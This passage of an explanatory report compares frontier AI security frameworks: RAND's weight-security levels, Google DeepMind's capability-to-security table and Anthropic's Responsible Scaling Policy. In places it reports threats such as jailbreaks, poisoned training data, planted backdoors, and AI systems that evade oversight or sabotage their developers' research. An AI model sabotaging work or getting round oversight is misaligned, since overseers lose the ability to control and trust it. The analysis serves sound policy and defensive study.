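The levels are very unevenly spaced. The OC5 budget is a hundred times the OC4 budget, so a company that prepares for ordinary state espionage is still far from ready for a state's highest-priority operation.

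A single ranking also hides differences between types of attacker. OC3 combines criminal gangs, who have money and tools but no inside access, with employees, who have access but far fewer resources. RAND grouped them because stopping either takes a similar investment, although the necessary measures only partly overlap. The SL3 benchmark, RAND's list of suggested measures for that level, therefore includes both sets. A company worried mainly about its own staff would have to pick out the relevant measures itself.

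### From attack methods to security levels

RAND identified 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, and grouped them into nine categories. Many are familiar, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribery, placing a spy among job candidates, intercepting signals that leak from equipment, and armed break-ins. A few are specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers.

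Experts helped score how feasible each vector was for each attacker class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The scores determined roughly where defenses belong on the scale. If f(v, k) is the score of vector v for attacker class k, measures against that vector first appear at:

level(v) = the smallest k for which f(v, k) > 1

Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. A company would therefore need to address them only if it aimed beyond SL3, to stop states. RAND then revised its lists of measures with experts to account for how the measures interact and the need for a backup when one fails.

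A feasibility score estimates whether one operation could successfully use one method against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. It is not the overall chance that an attacker steals the weights, which rises with repeated attempts. If a company had a 90 percent chance of stopping each attempt, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds would be about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An SL4 system can probably stop most standard state operations, so a company could meet SL4 and still lose its weights.

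### What each level adds

SL1 consists of ordinary precautions, such as multifactor login and regular software updates, which should stop amateurs. Each higher level includes everything below it.

**SL2** should stop most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target. The company keeps its weights only on servers, logs every sensitive interaction with them, and has outsiders review its security. Most of the work is applying standard practices everywhere, since one forgotten copy of the weights can defeat the other protections. SL2 does not cover insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at this level.

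**SL3** should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The company gives fewer people access to the weights and makes them work through software that limits copying. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The company also needs two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

**SL4** should stop most standard operations by states. The company no longer trusts software alone for critical protections, because a state may know of many flaws that the software's makers have not found. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and at one megabyte per second a single terabyte would take more than 11 days to copy out. The benchmark also includes four independent layers of security, as well as confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect the weights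 while the model is running.

**SL5** is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, though its definition requires only that a company could "plausibly" claim to stop most of them. Except for copies in active use, the weights stay on a completely isolated network. Everyone who enters is supervised, and there are eight independent layers of security. In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

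These benchmarks include federal standards. SL3 includes NIST's rules for contractors that hold controlled unclassified information, SL4 includes FedRAMP High, and SL5 requires protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information. FedRAMP High is only one of about 40 measures that SL4 adds, so a cloud service with that authorization may still be far from meeting SL4.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must restrict access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer, and whether limits on outgoing data work at all. The scale is therefore least certain for the most dangerous attackers. Public evidence cannot settle much of this, because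 states keep most of their successful operations secret.

### Choosing a level for a model

RAND's scale measures the strength of protection but does not determine which models need it. RAND writes that the levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required". A developer that finds its model could help a novice make a pathogen cannot use the scale alone to choose a level such as SL3 or SL4. It first has to judge how much harm a thief could do, who might try to steal the model, and how much risk of theft is acceptable.

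FIPS 200 ties each impact level to a security baseline for federal agencies, but AI developers that use RAND's scale must write their own rule for choosing a security level. Two companies could therefore find the same dangerous ability in their models, choose different levels, and both describe their security accurately.

Someone other than the developer could make the choice. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sketches two plans. Under the first, a law would require developers to register high-risk models, and a new federal institute would apply requirements according to risk. The second would extend FedRAMP with high, medium and low tiers, based on the sensitivity of the data and the impact of a failure. It would impose less on the industry but would miss any developer that did not sell to the government.

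### A security goal and a list of measures

A company that says it has reached SL3 could mean that it can probably stop OC3 attackers, or that it has adopted the measures in the SL3 benchmark. Either claim can be true without the other, because a company might protect its weights well by unusual means, or adopt every listed measure but carry out several badly.

RAND warned that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It meant them as estimates of the minimum security a company would need, which the company's security team could use in making decisions. They are most useful for spotting a company that falls short in every area. Strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. Excellent software security, for example, will not stop someone from bribing an administrator.

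Companies can adopt RAND's scale without adopting its measures. Google DeepMind ties its levels to RAND's goals and principles but excludes the benchmarks, according to a footnote quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). For the highest level, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) builds on RAND's work.

The looser use of the scale, in which a developer commits only to a security goal, would be hard to audit. Unlike a federal agency, the developer can replace a measure without accounting for the change, and an outsider would need to test the whole system to know whether the replacement works.

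### Mostly a scale of confidentiality

RAND set aside integrity and availability, so its scale covers only the confidentiality of one asset, the model weights, but some of its measures also protect integrity. At SL3, for example, a company frequently compares its systems with a trusted reference copy to detect tampering, and a rule requiring two approvals can stop a single employee from copying or altering the weights.

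RAND left poisoned training data off its list of attack vectors because attackers are unlikely to use it to steal weights. A developer could adopt every SL4 measure and still train its model on malicious text from a public website, as happened with DeepSeek R1.

Availability receives even less attention, and some SL5 measures would reduce it. Staff may not connect outside equipment to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. The company also keeps no alternative way to recover its encryption keys, so losing a key could lock it out of its own data. These trade-offs are reasonable for a model whose theft would be catastrophic, but they would be a poor choice for the city's emergency-call model, which above all has to keep working.

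Sella Nevo, first author of the 2024 report, later applied SL5 to a broader goal in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposed a national program to protect AI systems from theft, malicious modification and sabotage. Nevo argued that the market gives companies too little reason to prevent tampering, because a backdoor planted by a foreign state for use in a future war does not hurt a company's profits in peacetime. This is a good reason to widen the goal, but the 2024 benchmarks would need additions to cover the wider goal.

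### A second scale for algorithmic insights

RAND's 2026 report gives algorithmic insights, such as better training methods, their own rating. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months because of such improvements. Unlike stolen weights, which are a single finished model, a stolen insight can be used in many later models, but the thief needs computing power, data and engineers to build them.

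Insights are harder to guard than weights because people can carry them in their heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 attack vectors, most taken from the earlier report. The six new ones include getting a researcher to reveal something in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and learning secrets from former employees. Some of the older methods, such as using exposed passwords, were rated feasible even for amateurs.

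The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five attacker classes. They rely mainly on compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2, teams informally share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorized people, and ISL4 separates the compartments with encryption. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and some staff might have to live on site. Such strict separation would seriously hinder AI research, which often advances by combining ideas from different teams.

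Several experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielding against leaked signals were worth the money, but most of those from intelligence work considered them essential for defending against states.

As with weights, the organization has to decide which insights to protect and from which attackers. The researchers did not try to estimate how much harm the theft of a particular insight would do.

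A developer can choose different levels for its weights and its insights. The report's example is SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights, which might suit a company that thinks attackers are more likely to target its weights. Rating insights higher than weights makes little sense, because each insight level normally includes the measures from the matching weight level, and a thief can work out some techniques from stolen weights. NIST uses a similar dependence between security objectives to justify the high-water mark. Here, protecting insights depends on protecting weights but mostly not the reverse, so separate ratings can still keep a developer from restricting its researchers more than it needs to.

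CNSS rates one system on three objectives, while RAND rates two assets and focuses mainly on confidentiality for both.

### Where developers stand

In the conference talk *Security* (May 2025), Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading AI developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, described this as a personal estimate because the companies had not published the information.

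Another outside assessment, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, guesses that OpenAI was slightly above SL2. It accepts Google DeepMind's statement that it had implemented SL2, but considers that level inadequate to prevent misuse of then-current models.

A later estimate is somewhat higher. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which covers events up to spring 2026, rates security at leading companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. It notes that Anthropic had adopted one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run, and had partly adopted another, limiting outgoing data, using network controls instead of hardware.

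The same article describes a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model. Reaching a model is different from stealing its weights, so the incident does not show that Anthropic was below SL3. But it raises doubts about whether Anthropic met the part of that benchmark that calls for suppliers' security to match the company's own.

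The estimates suggest progress between 2025 and 2026, but different people made them using broad judgments, and a half-level difference could easily reflect who was judging. There is more agreement that nobody has reached SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practices at leading developers fall short of it. Nevo wrote that no existing facility could make full use of an advanced model while defending it against the most capable states. The Institute and Nevo were both promoting work on SL5, so they had a reason to stress the gap, but their view matches RAND's 2024 conclusion.

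A company's security level can also fall without any change on its part, because attackers improve. RAND assessed what attackers could do in 2024, and AI has since made hacking faster. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and confirmation that someone can exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. RAND defines its attacker classes by people, time and money, and $10,000 now buys a more capable attack. A company that updated its software quickly enough for SL2 in 2024 may need to update it much faster to stop the same class of attacker today.

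## Google DeepMind: a table from capability to security level

RAND left developers to decide which models need which security level. Google DeepMind published a rule for that decision in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which lists five dangerous abilities and recommends a security level for each. This rule is the closest AI counterpart to the federal step from an impact level to a baseline. This edition of the framework, version 3.1 of 17 April 2026, was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

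### Five thresholds, three levels

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. Without safeguards, a model that reaches one could contribute to severe harm. "Uplift" means the extra help a model gives someone compared with a world without generative AI.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift | Help attackers with low to medium resources do additional harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
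| Cyber uplift | Help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, adding harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Acceleration of AI research | Has already been used to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
| Automation of AI research | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same total cost | 4 |

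Google DeepMind thinks every leading developer should meet at least these levels, and it says its own security may often exceed them. Unless an exception applies, the company considers further development of a model that reaches one of these thresholds acceptable only if the model's weights have the recommended protection. The security requirement therefore starts before release, whereas safeguards against customer misuse are required only when outsiders get access.

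The acceleration threshold is unusual because it depends on what a model has already done. A developer that waited for proof of faster progress could have a model that needed level 3 security with only level 2+ in place. To get earlier warning, Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. Reaching an alert threshold prompts a closer assessment and a response plan.

Each security level in Google DeepMind's table sets a goal "generally aligned" with RAND's level of the same number, whereas a federal impact level comes with a list of controls. The company does not adopt RAND's benchmarks and gives only brief examples of measures. Level 3 "may include" measures to prevent anyone from getting access alone, harden infrastructure and keep data from leaving. Level 4 may add isolation of the model weights, stronger data center security and fewer openings for attack.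 An auditor could not fail the company for omitting any one of these measures and would have to judge whether its security as a whole met the goal.

### What level 2+ adds

Google DeepMind starts from RAND's SL2, which does not cover insiders, and adds protection against them and against well-resourced attackers other than states. Its examples are:

- teams dedicated to insider risk
- background and identity checks for staff with sensitive access
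- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- isolated environments for processing untrusted inputs
- test attacks that imitate well-resourced intruders
- threat hunting, with staff ready to respond to incidents at any hour

CNSS strengthened NIST's baselines for similar reasons, and it too added threat hunting.

Despite its lower number, level 2+ is aimed at roughly the same attackers as RAND's SL3, insiders and criminal syndicates (class OC3), but its measures do not go as far. It is only at level 3 that Google DeepMind mentions preventing one person from gaining access alone. Background checks make it less likely that an employee will steal the weights but do not stop a trusted employee who decides to copy them.

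### Why each model gets its level

All five thresholds concern potentially severe harm, so an agency rating harm alone would probably put all five models in its highest category. Google DeepMind uses three different levels because it also considers who would want to steal the model, whether society could adapt to the theft, how useful the weights would be on their own, and how much the protection would slow innovation.

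For CBRN uplift, a leak could be highly damaging because defenses against some of these weapons are hard to build, which favors strong security. But Google DeepMind argues that the people such a model would help most have limited resources and are unlikely to be as good at stealing weights as an OC3 group. This argument is incomplete because the thief and the user may be different people. A criminal group could steal the weights and sell them, or an employee could publish them, giving the model to people who could not have stolen it themselves.

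The reasoning also barely changed when the company raised the level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0 of the same policy, used the same argument about attackers to support level 2. That argument is a better reason for not choosing level 3 than for moving from level 2 to 2+. The change log in version 3.1 gives protection against non-state actors and insiders as a separate reason.

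For cyber uplift, Google DeepMind acknowledges that well-resourced states might want the model, but recommends a security level that is not designed to stop them. It expects automated cyber defense and social adaptation to limit the damage if the model is stolen, and concludes that the benefit of higher security probably does not justify the harm to innovation. Whether it is wise to accept this risk depends on how fast defenders can react, and they have less time now that AI has made hacking faster.

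Google DeepMind assigns harmful manipulation level 2+ because it expects the harm to develop more slowly and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Both are reasons to avoid security measures that would substantially slow innovation. The company does not discuss who might steal such a model.

A model that accelerates AI research could help a thief build more powerful models, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern them. Google DeepMind therefore recommends substantially stronger security, but no higher than level 3. It expects the acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's working methods, so a thief who took only the weights would get less of the benefit.

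With full automation, a thief with enough computing power might quickly reach abilities far beyond those in the rest of the table, and there might be no effective defense. The company recommends level 4 here because the possible harm outweighs the "substantial innovation costs". Level 4 is not meant to stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, and the table has no level 5.

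Google DeepMind cites cost in its reasons for every row except CBRN uplift. A federal agency considers cost only after rating the harm, when it chooses and adjusts controls. Google DeepMind considers it when setting the level itself, so "2+" could mean modest harm, weak attackers or expensive protection. The published reasons largely make up for this, because readers can see why each level isn't higher and dispute it. But the reasons don't show how much each consideration counted, so nobody could use them to work out the right level for a sixth capability.

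### One level for theft and tampering

Version 3.1 covers both theft and "unauthorized modification" of model weights. Google DeepMind groups them because either could let someone remove a model's safeguards and use its dangerous abilities. The security measures in version 3.0 covered only theft.

Each row still has a single security level for both threats, and only the reasons for CBRN uplift mention modification. The reasoning in the cyber row, for instance, depends on society's ability to respond to a theft. It is little help in judging what would happen if an intruder secretly altered the copy that Google runs, because people might not know there was anything to respond to.

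RAND's scale was designed around theft, so it offers little guidance on tampering. The review of training data at level 2+ does protect integrity, because it could catch poisoned data. But the table doesn't show whether a model that needs level 3 protection against theft needs a higher or lower level against tampering.

Google DeepMind sets no level for availability. The nearest equivalent is in its review of safeguards, which can consider how likely someone is to deactivate the safeguards and what would happen as a result.

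### A model that reaches two thresholds

If a new model can greatly assist cyberattacks and has also sped up Google's AI research, the cyber threshold calls for security level 2+ and the acceleration threshold for level 3. Google DeepMind states no rule for combining the two levels, so the reader has to infer one.

The most natural inference is that the higher level applies. Each recommendation is a minimum, and a model has to meet the conditions for every threshold it reaches. Google DeepMind also says that level 3 may include the measures from level 2+, and level 4 those from both lower levels. If the levels are fully cumulative, the rule is:

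security level = max(level for each threshold reached) = max(2+, 3) = 3

This would be a high-water mark across dangerous abilities, whereas NIST's is across security objectives.

Taking the maximum could understate the security needed for a model that reaches both thresholds. Google DeepMind says it chose the measures for each threshold with only that threshold in mind, but a state may want a model with both abilities more than it would want a model with either alone. The company also keeps the security level for the cyber threshold at 2+ partly because it expects society to adapt, yet it warns in the acceleration row that theft of a model at that threshold could weaken society's ability to adapt to powerful AI. A model that reached both thresholds would therefore undermine one of the reasons for the lower level.

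Google DeepMind allows stricter security on other grounds, but unlike the federal method, its process has no step for checking whether the whole needs more protection than the separate ratings indicate.

Google would also need a safety case for each threshold before releasing the model to the public. A safety case is a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The acceleration threshold also requires a safety case for high-risk uses inside Google, such as automating AI research.

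The research half of this example still appears hypothetical. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some components were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

### When a lower level is enough

A model that reaches a critical level does not always have to get the recommended security. Google DeepMind allows three exceptions, which apply to the research thresholds as well as the misuse ones:

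- The company can "otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". Its example is security that matches or exceeds what other models with similar capabilities or risks receive.
- It can decide that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".
- It can adjust the recommended level if its understanding of the risk changes, for example because the model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

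The third exception has the clearest justification. If anyone can download or easily steal an equally capable model, guarding Google's closely prevents little harm. The second exception follows from open release itself, because a developer cannot keep weights secret after publishing them. But this exception would in principle allow Google to publish a model from the level 4 row if it judged the benefits large enough.

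The first exception is the most troubling because it uses other developers' security as the standard. If two competitors had models that accelerated AI research and protected them only at level 2, Google could do the same and call that adequate under its policy. If every developer reasoned this way, none would have to reach level 3. This is hard to reconcile with Google's argument that strong security works only if the whole field adopts it.

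Google DeepMind does not say who must approve a lower security level or whether that person must record the reasons. An agency that removes a control from a federal baseline must get the change approved and record the reasons.

In version 3.1, the company tightened the surrounding text slightly by removing the words "for example" before its conditions for accepting a model. In version 3.0, those words implied that there might be other conditions.

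### Tracked capability levels

Version 3.1 also introduced two tracked capability levels, which cover risks of "significant but not severe" harm. One concerns CBRN attacks by the same kind of attacker as the critical level, but with less serious results. The other concerns stealth and situational awareness, a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use details of the setting it runs in. A model reaches that level if the company cannot rule out that, without further safeguards, it would significantly undermine human control.

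These thresholds bring the policy slightly closer to the federal impact scale by adding a second degree of harm. Google DeepMind recommends no specific security level for either threshold, so they do not extend the security table. For stealth and situational awareness, it requires only that it judge the security adequate or decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a team member at the research organization GovAI, welcomes the earlier thresholds but points out that the company does not explain where significant CBRN harm ends and severe harm begins. The author also calls the stealth definition "notably vague" because it is unclear which tests would show that a model meets it. NIST's scale is similarly vague, though its highest level mentions loss of life.

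### How the policy has changed

The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, called for tiered security. In February 2025, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025) announced a second version that linked capabilities to security levels, with particularly high levels for AI research. Version 3.0 added harmful manipulation as a risk in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explained that the company would also review large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities.

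Between versions 3.0 and 3.1, the company raised the security level for all three misuse thresholds from 2 to 2+ and kept the research thresholds at levels 3 and 4. It also merged AI research into one category with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In version 3.0, the company had treated misalignment as exploratory and assigned it no security level.

The GovAI commentator considers the new version an improvement, especially for its stronger protection against insiders. The main criticism is that outsiders still have few ways to hold the company to its policy. A new section on governance mentions reviews and escalation procedures but does not identify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google DeepMind says it may involve outside experts "as needed", but does not specify when or what information they would receive.

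## Anthropic: from fixed safety levels to arguments for safety

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tied security to capability before Google DeepMind did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out numbered tiers of safeguards. The company promised not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It put one of the higher tiers into effect in May 2025. In February 2026 it stopped defining tiers for future models and began describing the arguments a developer should be able to make about the models' safety.

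### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic calls the tiers AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In version 1 of the policy, an ASL was both a class of models and the safeguards for that class. Version 2.0, from October 2024, used the term only for the safeguards and added separate capability thresholds, so the company could respond to a specific ability instead of a broad category of model.

Each ASL has a deployment standard, which guards against misuse by customers and staff, and a security standard, which mainly protects the weights. A threshold could call for one without the other. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, was the last edition built this way. It had four thresholds:

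| Threshold | What the model can do | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and deploy, CBRN weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve weapons development by a moderately resourced state program | ASL-4 deployment and security (expected) |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher | ASL-3 security, and a case that the risk from misaligned models is acceptable |
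| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a similar case |

Cyberattacks had no threshold, only a promise of further study.

Anthropic had to show that a new model was far enough below a threshold. If it could not, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold, so uncertainty led to more protection.

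Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but never finished ASL-4. It originally promised to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. It dropped that promise in version 2.1, in March 2025, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be close to designing new pathogens but far from replacing a researcher, so a single level for both abilities would be misleading. Federal impact levels mostly avoid this problem because they are based on the severity of harm, which staff can rank whatever its cause. A company can also use levels of protection without levels of capability. Google DeepMind, for example, has five separate capability thresholds but only three security levels.

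### What ASL-3 security required

ASL-2 security should stop most opportunistic attackers. For ASL-3, Anthropic had to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights. The ASL-3 standard covered attempts by the criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted state programs in METR's summary, and by hacktivists and some employees.

It left out state programs that target Anthropic specifically. It also left out about ten other groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown flaws. Anthropic expected its tests to confirm that the model would not make these attackers much more dangerous. That is plausible for a state that already has weapons scientists, but whoever steals the model may not be the one who uses it.

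To meet the standard, Anthropic had to do four things:

- map the likely attackers, their methods and the assets at risk
- follow recognized security frameworks, including NIST's catalog of controls and RAND's report on model weights, and extend them where necessary
- plan audits, including independent test attacks
- show that any partner hosting its models met the same criteria

These are goals more than controls. Anthropic had made them less prescriptive in version 2.0 so that it could change its methods as it learned. It gave few numbers, though it did expect 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security or closely related tasks.

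If Anthropic missed the standard, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If those failed, it had to delete the weights, and it could not train an equally capable model until the standard was in place. These rules gave the company a strong reason to finish the security work on time, but also a reason to narrow the standard if the work fell behind.

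### The activation for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not established that the model needed it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company could no longer rule out the need.

The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for ASL-2 to be enough, but it had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better, scoring higher on tasks about acquiring viruses. It also behaved more worryingly when experts probed it, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less and did not come close to the threshold. Anthropic also checked that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4.

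On the security side, the company added more than 100 controls. It singled out these:

- **Limits on outgoing data.** Anthropic called its first limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until a thief could hardly copy a model without being noticed.
- **Two-person approval.** An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically.
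- **Approved software only.** Company devices block programs that are not on an approved list.
- **Stricter code review.** Some changes to sensitive code need extra reviewers, and programmers must sign their changes cryptographically.

Security staff made up 5.2 percent of employees, just above the bottom of the expected range. Anthropic also listed remaining work, including "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". It did not publish how many exceptions there were or who had approved them, so outsiders could not tell how much of the standard was not applied in practice.

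Most of the deployment work went into classifiers, separate AI models that read prompts and answers and block dangerous ones. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Leaving out insiders

In the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3, version 2.2 of its policy narrowed the group of insiders the standard had to protect against. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone inside the company working for a state.

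"Sophisticated" here refers to access, not skill. Employees count as sophisticated if they have continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. ASL-3 therefore still covered attacks by a recruiter who tried to break into those systems, but not by an engineer who worked on them every day.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each threshold that required ASL-3 security. For CBRN-3, it feared that large numbers of people would get access to an unguarded model. It thought this was less likely to happen through theft than through a universal jailbreak, a way of writing prompts that reliably defeats a model's safeguards. It also argued that the number of employees who could steal the weights was too small to change the risk significantly. For AI R&D-4, it feared that AI systems inside the company would sabotage its work on their own, which generally does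 not require anyone to steal a model.

Anthropic distinguished between kinds of loss without using the federal names for them. Theft of model weights is a loss of confidentiality. Sabotage by an AI system is a loss of integrity when the system corrupts code, training data or research results. A jailbreak is harder to classify, because it can reveal dangerous knowledge while the weights stay secret and unaltered. The company relaxed its protection against theft because it thought other dangers were greater.

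At AI R&D-4, the only fixed security requirement was a standard for preventing theft. Anthropic left sabotage to the written case it would have to make about misaligned models. Separate ratings would have made that decision easier to see and question, because readers could have asked why the only fixed requirement addressed theft if sabotage was the main danger.

The argument about CBRN-3 is incomplete because having few employees with access makes theft of the weights less likely but does not reduce the damage. An employee who published the weights would give everyone permanent access to a model without safeguards, whereas the company can often fix a jailbreak within days or weeks. Anthropic warned in its activation report that stolen weights would allow "persistent and unfettered access", which it considered central to the threat.

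Anthropic answered that the abilities covered by ASL-3 did not warrant protection against these insiders, and that it would keep strengthening its defenses to prepare for higher levels. It also required two-person approval for any employee who needed the weights, including those the standard excluded. The revision therefore reduced what Anthropic had to prove but may not have changed its defenses much. By contrast, Google DeepMind added insider protection to its lowest security level a year later.

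The timing is harder to defend. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critique of the company's later risk assessments, the blogger thezvi argues that developers should honor a threshold even when they think a particular case should not count, because otherwise they will find reasons to change the rules whenever a release is near. The blogger also accepts that companies must sometimes relax a rule, since otherwise they would never write strict ones. Anthropic describes its policy as a living document and publishes a log of changes, so readers can at least find each revision and the reason for it.

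### Why Anthropic stopped defining levels

In explaining version 3.0 in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that ASL-3 had been feasible at reasonable cost and had pushed the company to build better safeguards. It said the thresholds had worked less well, because models had clearly approached some of them but tests could not show whether the models had crossed them.

Biology was the main example. Claude models now passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

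Anthropic had similar trouble with research automation. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that ruling out the threshold had come to depend on more subjective judgments than it would like.

Anthropic could still respond to doubt by adding safeguards, as it had for Opus 4, but the doubt weakened its case for asking governments and competitors to do the same. It also thought the highest levels, such as RAND's SL5, might be impossible for one company to reach alone. It considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they would be easy to meet, but rejected the idea because it would defeat the purpose of the policy.

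### The table in version 3

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced the old thresholds with a table that separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The table in version 3.4, from July 2026, has the same structure:

| Threshold | Anthropic's plan | Recommendation for all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon: significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Argue that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe; prevent opportunistic theft |
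| New types of chemical or biological weapon: a substitute for scarce experts | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Make a similar argument about well-resourced groups; security roughly at RAND SL4 |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: enough access and autonomy to make serious sabotage plausible | Report on abilities, monitoring and risk | Argue that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
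| Automated research: dramatic acceleration or full automation | Research new forms of security, keep and analyze central records of AI development, test safeguards and publish results | Argue that state-backed users, malicious insiders and the AI itself will not cause a catastrophe; security roughly at RAND SL4 |

Nuclear and radiological weapons no longer appear, and cyberattacks still have no threshold.

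The strongest existing security standard in Anthropic's own plan is ASL-3. SL4 appears only among the recommendations, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone because the overall risk also depends on its competitors. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met one of the plan's goals, which was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all participants in its public reward program combined.

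The recommendation for automated research is also stricter than its reference to SL4 suggests, because it includes users backed by "top-tier states", and SL4 is not meant to stop those states' top-priority operations. Anthropic allows some flexibility by tying the requirement to the strongest plausible attacker who is not part of a credible safety agreement.

At this threshold, a developer should be able to argue that even employees with the most access, up to the chief executive, could not use the AI to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic mentions unauthorized modification of models as well as theft, and treats dangerous goals in the AI itself separately. This covers more kinds of loss than ASL-3 security did, but it is only a recommendation.

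### Moving thresholds

Anthropic has revised the thresholds since February. It first set the research threshold at a model able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined annual gain is ninefold (3 × 3), and two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9²).

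In version 3.4, the doubling must plausibly come largely from automation and seem likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic would not count AI research tools that only made up for a slowdown elsewhere. A model could also reach the threshold if it could replace the company's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost.

Anthropic changed its threshold for new weapons in version 3.3. It had previously asked whether a model could significantly help a group cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. It now counts harm comparable to COVID-19, but asks only whether the model can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. thezvi accepts expert replacement as the main scenario but worries that Anthropic will overlook others.

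### Arguments in place of control lists

In an appendix on ASLs, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, calls a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid". The company prefers to state what a developer should argue and which attackers the argument should address. It still uses ASL-2 and ASL-3 to describe the protection of its existing models.

This makes sense because a list written in 2023 would have missed many ways models now work, such as running code and using computers on their own. However, ASL-3 had already become mostly a set of goals in 2024, so lists of controls cannot explain all the older policy's problems. Lists can also be flexible, since federal agencies adjust theirs and record why.

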